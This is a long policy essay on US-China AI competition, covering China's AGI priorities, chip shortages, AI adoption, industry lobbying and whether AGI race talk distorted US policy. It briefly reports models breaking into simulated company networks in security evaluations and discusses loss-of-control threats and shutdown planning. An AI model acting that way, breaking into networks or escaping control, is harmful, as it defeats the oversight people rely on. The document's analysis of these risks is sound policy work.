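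The Jamestown Foundation concludes that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese Communist Party and that Beijing sees frontier research and wide use as helping each other. This is a good objection to the view that a country must choose between them, since sales to factories can pay for research. But the foundation links too many things to AGI. For example, it calls the AI Plus targets "AGI-linked", although they cover smart home devices.

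Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced that AGI will change everything. In this account, the push for AGI comes from scientists rather than the leadership, and they present their AGI work as part of AI Plus. Many of them expect to reach AGI through robots, so a grant labeled as robotics may pay for AGI research.

Qian also warns against judging China's efforts by how often people there talk about AGI. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that collects its agents' experience and uses it to train the model further. It also said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, though the number means little without a measure of their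 quality. Both organizations were working on parts of recursive self-improvement, though neither called its work that.

In an August 2026 CNAS paper on superpowers and AGI, Jacob Stokes reached a similar view to Qian's. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. The evidence fits this view better than either camp's. Some Chinese companies and institutes are trying to reach AGI, with some official support, but the government puts much more effort into chips and everyday uses of AI.

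### Choice or shortage?

If a shortage of chips is the only thing stopping China from racing to AGI, selling it more chips could start the race Washington fears. If China has chosen a different goal, the same sales would be less dangerous, and export controls would achieve less.

The chip shortage explains much of the companies' behaviour. Chan says they concentrate on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever-larger models when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Qian suspects the shortage has even influenced what researchers believe. The theory that AGI will come from robots learning in the real world is attractive in a country with many factories and few chips, while Americans, who have the chips, tend to believe it will come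 from computing power and code.

The government has had more choice. It has shown it can run a crash program, but the program Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like" is for chips. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, while Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026.

The government also encourages companies to buy Chinese chips even though Nvidia's are better. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina forum that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese processors. If Chinese leaders thought AGI would decide everything within two years, they would probably want the best chips now, whoever made them. Accepting worse chips to build up a domestic industry makes more sense in a long competition. But they might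 also accept worse chips if they wanted to race and expected Washington to cut off supplies again.

Chinese leaders' priorities could change as the country's chips improve. A government that was content to explore AGI in 2026 could decide to race in 2030, with far more computing power of its own. Even a government that isn't interested in racing may be unwilling to slow down. Before the September summit, Rapley (2026) wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing regarded runaway AI as an American problem and did not intend to hold back its own progress because of it.

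### Does China use AI more?

China's strongest claim to lead is in robots. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, though it also has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. Many industrial robots only repeat a fixed movement, so they need little AI. Humanoid robots need more. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 of them in 2025, but carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are still only experimenting with them on their assembly lines.

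Driverless taxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States, according to the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang in the DigiChina forum. She credits Chinese regulators, who set up test zones and wrote rules for liability and insurance. The number of cities doesn't show how many people use the taxis, however, and Chan says Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in the technology.

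The United States appears to be ahead in using AI for office work. No survey of Chinese businesses seems comparable to the Census Bureau's, but cloud use is a rough substitute, since many companies use AI through a cloud service. Schaefer cites figures from a Chinese state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies have usually preferred to run their own computers, which leaves scarce AI chips scattered among many small data centers.

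Chinese models have done very well abroad. They have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Alibaba's Qwen has become more popular than Meta's Llama. But this comparison leaves out the best American models, which aren't available to download. Downloads also bring in no money directly, and American companies earn much more from their models.

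Foreign use of Chinese models is diffusion in the sense of exports. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, for example, so an American company gets the savings. China may gain influence if foreign developers get used to its tools, but their use of those tools doesn't make China's own factories and offices more productive.

### Ding's "diffusion deficit"

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Even so, people who warn that China is winning by using AI more widely often rely on Ding's theory.

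He started with the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted some of these into measures of innovation, such as research spending by the top companies, and others into measures of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks, so a lower number is better.

| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States | Gap |
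|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 | 20.3 |

Ding gave other figures in his testimony to support this view. China ranked 83rd for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Only 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. He acknowledged exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, but thought they were not typical. He compared China with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, whose technological strength outsiders overestimated because they paid too much attention to its innovations.

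The ranks depend on which indicators Ding counted as diffusion, and all the data predates ChatGPT. Some of his testimony is also out of date. He told the senators that Chinese language models were years behind, but the gap is now about seven months. He also thought these models were still too expensive for many small Chinese businesses. Open models that are free to download have since removed part of that expense, though businesses still need computers and skilled staff to run them.

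There is less evidence that the deficit itself has closed. Ding reported that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. The newer figures of 60% and 28% come from a different measure, but the American rate is still about twice China's. Ben Murphy of CSET, who edits translations of Chinese policy documents, thinks the five-year plan's emphasis on companies is a tacit admission that China is getting worse at turning university research into products.

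AI Plus is partly an attempt to fix such problems, but the government's other aims can conflict with it. Rapley reports that the government has pressed employers to slow job losses. A factory owner who can't cut staff has less reason to pay for AI that would do the workers' jobs.

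## Whether the AGI framing has distorted US priorities

If China's government has not put AGI ahead of everything else, the United States may have paid a price for assuming that it had. Critics of the AGI framing make four charges, and evidence for one often says little about the others:

- Money has gone to giant models that should have gone to putting AI to use.
- Companies use the idea of a race to get government contracts, chips, electricity and light regulation.
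- Talk of AGI draws attention away from workers and from the harm AI already does.
- Talk of a race makes it harder to cooperate with China, and may start the race it describes.

### Whether money moved from adoption to giant models

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn oppose pursuing AGI when it takes resources from adoption. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, goes further and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Nobody can say exactly what AGI is or when it will arrive, but its promoters expect it to solve some of the world's hardest problems, so they can use it to justify almost any cost today. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate costs of AI on the grounds that people aren't organized to solve climate change. On this reasoning, the best climate plan is to build more data centers and hope that AGI solves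 the problem.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls promises of this kind "deep hype". Ordinary hype often ends in disappointment once people can try the product, but investors can stay excited about AGI for much longer because nobody can check a promise about an undefined future.

AI Now also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The government spent a billion dollars seeking general advances in AI and, by AI Now's account, didn't achieve its goals.

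A "Manhattan Project-like program" of the kind the U.S.-China Commission wanted would be good evidence that the AGI framing is distorting US priorities today, but Congress hasn't created or funded one. The Pentagon committee that Congress set up to prepare for more advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. The largest sums are private. The Stargate figure below comes from Belsunces Gonçalves, and the Pentagon figures come from Transformer.

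| Money | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Planned 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | Companies |
| Stargate, a data center program (announced total) | $500 billion | Companies, with Trump's endorsement |
| Pentagon budget request for AI, 2021 | About $800 million | Government |
| Pentagon budget request for AI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | Government |

The four companies planned to spend about 360 times as much in 2026 as the Pentagon had requested for AI in 2024. Stargate's backers would not have redirected the $500 billion to public programs such as community colleges if they had lost interest in AGI.

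The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled in three years, but the argument for the increase was largely about using AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that the winner would be the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". That view is close to Jeffrey Ding's.

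The government also supports frontier AI development at little expense, such as through faster permits and the use of federal land. This kind of support could more plausibly displace AI adoption. If a data center takes the only spare grid connection in a county, a factory has to wait for the next one. But most data centers can also run the AI tools that the factory might use, so even this isn't a clear case of frontier development displacing adoption.

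Federal AI staffing did suffer, though for a different reason. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, which they say meant dismissing most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including on AI safety. That was bad for AI adoption in federal agencies, but the aim was to shrink the government, not to move people to AGI.

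No public accounts appear to separate federal AI spending and staff for frontier computing from those for adoption, training and standards. Even with such accounts, proving distortion would require knowing what the government would otherwise have done with the money. For example, if Congress spent $1 billion on a computing cluster but would otherwise have put $200 million of it into training federal employees and the rest into roads and fighter jets, the cluster would have displaced only $200 million of training.

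One would also need to know how much good the $200 million would have done. Agencies often struggle with security approvals and old records, which extra training wouldn't fix. The cluster might have produced a model that made the training more worthwhile.

Defenders of frontier investment can point out that it produces the tools that later spread. The Pentagon's employees use models from companies that are trying to build AGI, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their tools to the whole government for $1 each. Private investors had paid to develop those tools. Agencies still had to prepare their own records, but the pursuit of AGI did not stop them from doing so. On the public evidence, this is the weakest of the four charges.

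### What companies have asked for

Companies' use of the AI race to get what they want is much better documented. When the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in early 2025, the leading developers linked their requests to national security. Abiri (2025) quotes several of their submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

| Company | Argument | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from a "patchwork" of AI rules, with voluntary cooperation between companies and the federal government |
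| Google | The country is in a "global AI competition" | A federal override of state laws that affect frontier models |
| Anthropic | Authoritarian governments are courting American AI companies | More energy, fewer barriers to deploying AI, and federal capacity to assess powerful models |

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which cited the country in support of every proposal. One proposal was to let AI companies train on copyrighted material. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI argued that copyright limits would hurt American prospects in the AGI race.

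Opponents of technology regulation were citing competition with China before the current interest in AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists three proposals that opponents fought with the same argument: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill on safety testing, because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

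Legislators have adopted the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which industry witnesses connected light regulation with American values, and several senators then did the same. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

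The companies are also spending on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor its AI agenda. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Companies got much of what they asked for. The Action Plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, about two months before the submissions, so the companies were mostly asking a sympathetic administration to continue. They also failed to get some of what they wanted, such as a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House voted for in May 2025 but which did not become law.

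Most of this lobbying was about China or AI in general, and some of it didn't mention AGI. Zuckerberg, for example, was defending facial recognition. The Trump administration made similar arguments about a race while its advisers were dismissing the idea of imminent AGI. Companies could keep using China to argue against regulation even if Washington stopped talking about AGI.

Companies can profit from the application-focused framing too. OpenAI's submission also cited China as a reason for the government to adopt more AI, which would mean more customers for OpenAI. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

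Having a financial interest doesn't make someone insincere. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers, and Rendall and colleagues think the same. After publishing "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. A cynic would have started that fund, but so would anyone who believed the essays. (Critics have funders as well. Transformer discloses that its main one, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and CSET and once gave OpenAI $30 million.)

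The companies' interests also conflict. AI Now calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for the industry because export controls reduce sales at Nvidia and Oracle. Dario Amodei supports those controls and in 2026 called for limits on the pace of frontier development, including at his own company. These positions are hard to explain if the race is only a sales pitch, although David Sacks would answer that Amodei expects to gain from the rules.

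### Whether deregulation buys security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security, but he questions whether a country becomes safer by dropping rules to move faster, a trade he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the trade makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the country is more secure overall without those rules. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

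He argues that the lead is short, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks giving up permanent safety for a lead of a few months is a terrible bargain. People who expect recursive self-improvement will reply that a few months may be enough. "Permanent" is also too strong, because governments can restore rules they have dropped. By December 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised to remove barriers, was in effect approving frontier models before their release.

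Abiri also argues that good regulation can help innovation by making the rules clear. Much of the research he cites is about environmental law, where one review found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is encouraging, but the effect depends on the rule. A company can publish a safety report in a week while it trains its next model. Amodei's proposed wait between models would hold a company back much more, especially once AI could build new models quickly.

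His last argument is that deregulation will lead to worse cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI systems that nobody can control. Fast copying weakens this argument too. If Chinese companies can match an American model in seven months and let anyone download theirs, an American safety rule may delay the misuse of that capability by only seven months. That delay would still help people building defenses, and rules on how American hospitals or armed forces use AI would keep their value. But rules meant to keep dangerous knowledge away from everyone would need China's cooperation.

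### Whether AGI crowds out present harms

A rule about superintelligence does not help a clerk who loses a benefit claim to a faulty algorithm. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that attention, money and regulation increasingly go to hypothetical future systems, while workers and people under surveillance depend on outdated laws. Biden's 2023 AI order, for instance, mentioned civil rights, competition and labor, but its best-known requirement for companies was to report on very large models.

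AI Now is also concerned with who counts as an expert. Nurses have argued for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. AI Now argues that people who expect AGI to transform all work start treating workers as collateral damage and stop asking what workers know about their own jobs.

AI Now's view of the technology has held up less well. In 2025 it wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and cited critics who thought AI could only reflect or remix what people had already made. In 2026 AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The nurses' complaint doesn't depend on AI being shallow, though, and more capable AI probably makes it more urgent.

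Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77% of AI researchers in one survey would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This shows what researchers would prefer, but not that the pursuit of AGI has displaced other priorities.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or nothing. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about problems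 such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but this effect did not appear in a larger experiment a few weeks later.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) provides similar evidence from message tests with 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

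These studies are good evidence that voters can worry about both. They are much weaker evidence about Congress, where time spent on one hearing can't be spent on another. A better test would be to compare the number of hearings, bills and staff devoted to labor, privacy and discrimination before and after 2022. If those numbers fell as work on AGI rose, that would suggest AGI crowded out the other issues. If both rose, interest in AGI may have drawn legislators to AI in general.

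The failed bills on AI Now's list don't prove that the AGI framing has distorted US priorities, because their opponents talked mainly about China. AI Now says the industry has used that argument since the mid-2010s, well before most legislators had heard of AGI. Concern about AGI can also put labor on the agenda, as it did in RAND's games about economic disruption.

Replacing the AGI framing with an adoption campaign would not satisfy AI Now, which wants the people affected by AI to help decide whether to use it at all. Most people who put applications first want wider use of AI. A hospital rushing to meet an adoption target could ignore its nurses even if the AGI framing had no influence on its decisions.

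### Whether race talk creates a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the AGI framing has distorted US priorities. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". By "fiction" he means the race, not AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he accepts that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He fears that the United States will race because of a mistaken belief about China, and that China will then start racing in response.

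In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe opportunities for cooperation that they think Washington has neglected. In February 2025, for example, Chinese AI experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and proposed a framework for working together. But the international network of those institutes had no Chinese members, and the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

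Describing AI development as a race may also undercut people in China who want safety rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking could increase the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

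One weakness of the case is that Chinese leaders were using competitive language about AI before talk of AGI became popular in Washington. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Beijing also dropped a draft requirement for advance licenses from its 2023 rules for generative AI, and some scholars think it did so partly to help Chinese companies compete. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. Still, it suggests that China didn't need American talk of AGI to see AI as a contest, even if it wasn't racing to superintelligence.

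Race talk also didn't stop Trump and Xi from agreeing to an AI dialogue in September 2026. The agreement is thin, and better relations might have produced a stronger one sooner. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, so American policy has been less consistent than the slogans suggest. Chinese leaders may reasonably pay more attention to chip policy than to the slogans.

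Showing that the race was self-fulfilling would require evidence that Beijing changed its plans because of what Americans said or did about AGI. The closest evidence so far is China's crash program for chips, but American export controls are a likelier cause of that program than speeches are. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing decided to concentrate the country's computing power in one AGI laboratory soon after the United States began a Manhattan Project for AGI.

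The charge is about the future, though, so proof would come only after the damage was done. Rendall and colleagues suggest a precaution that would require little sacrifice. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It could likewise share methods of keeping AI under control with China, since it would gain nothing if China lost control of a superintelligence.

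### Whether putting adoption first left the government unprepared

People who expect AGI can also accuse the other camp of distorting priorities. A government that thinks of AI as a useful office tool may not plan for a model that escapes control, helps terrorists or puts a million people out of work in a year.

In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and other groups discussed such risks at the US Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), concludes that the government had "invested heavily in AI development and adoption" but lacked robust contingency plans for dangerous future systems. Several speakers thought agencies were working mostly on today's uses of AI. These conclusions are not surprising, because the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause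 in frontier development, paid for the report and helped to organize the meeting. But the advances of 2026 soon provided a test.

| 2026 | What AI did | What the government had |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke into a small simulated company network | A legal deadline for the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, with no public sign of the committee by the end of June |
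| June | | A new order that provided for classified tests of models |
| October | AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems | A new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials |
| December | Two OpenAI models broke into a much harder network | A demand for outside audits by the end of the year, and three bills that had not passed |

The Action Plan had already called for tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Commerce Department already had a testing office. Officials acted within months of becoming worried. But much of what they relied on in December did not exist in April. The results on both simulated networks came from Britain's AI Security Institute.

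The charge is largely right that preparation for misuse and loss of control is lacking. Preparation for sudden job loss is still untested, because AI hasn't yet had a large effect on total employment.

It is less clear that putting adoption first was to blame. The Trump advisers who dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent had little reason to plan for it. The administration also revoked Biden's order and targeted probationary employees who worked on AI safety. None of this made it easier for agencies to use AI. Horowitz and Kahn, who want adoption to come first, also want officials to keep thinking about AGI.

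Preparing for AI emergencies is cheap compared with adoption or frontier computing. A few dozen technical experts, regular exercises and a plan for shutting down a dangerous model would cost a tiny fraction of what agencies need to modernize their computers. Participants at the Capitol meeting discussed a coordination center, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would bring together intelligence and planning for these emergencies without running AI development.

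Rapid adoption makes that preparation more important, because a hidden flaw in a model can do more damage in a system open to the whole Pentagon than in a small pilot project. When Pete Hegseth accepted the risks of imperfect alignment, he was arguing for faster adoption, not for AGI.

The government also can't avoid the problem by declining to race. Several people at the Capitol meeting argued that competition between companies, more than any national strategy, was driving frontier AI. Those companies will keep releasing more capable models whether or not the government treats AGI as a goal, and foreign governments and criminals will be able to use some of them as soon as American agencies can.
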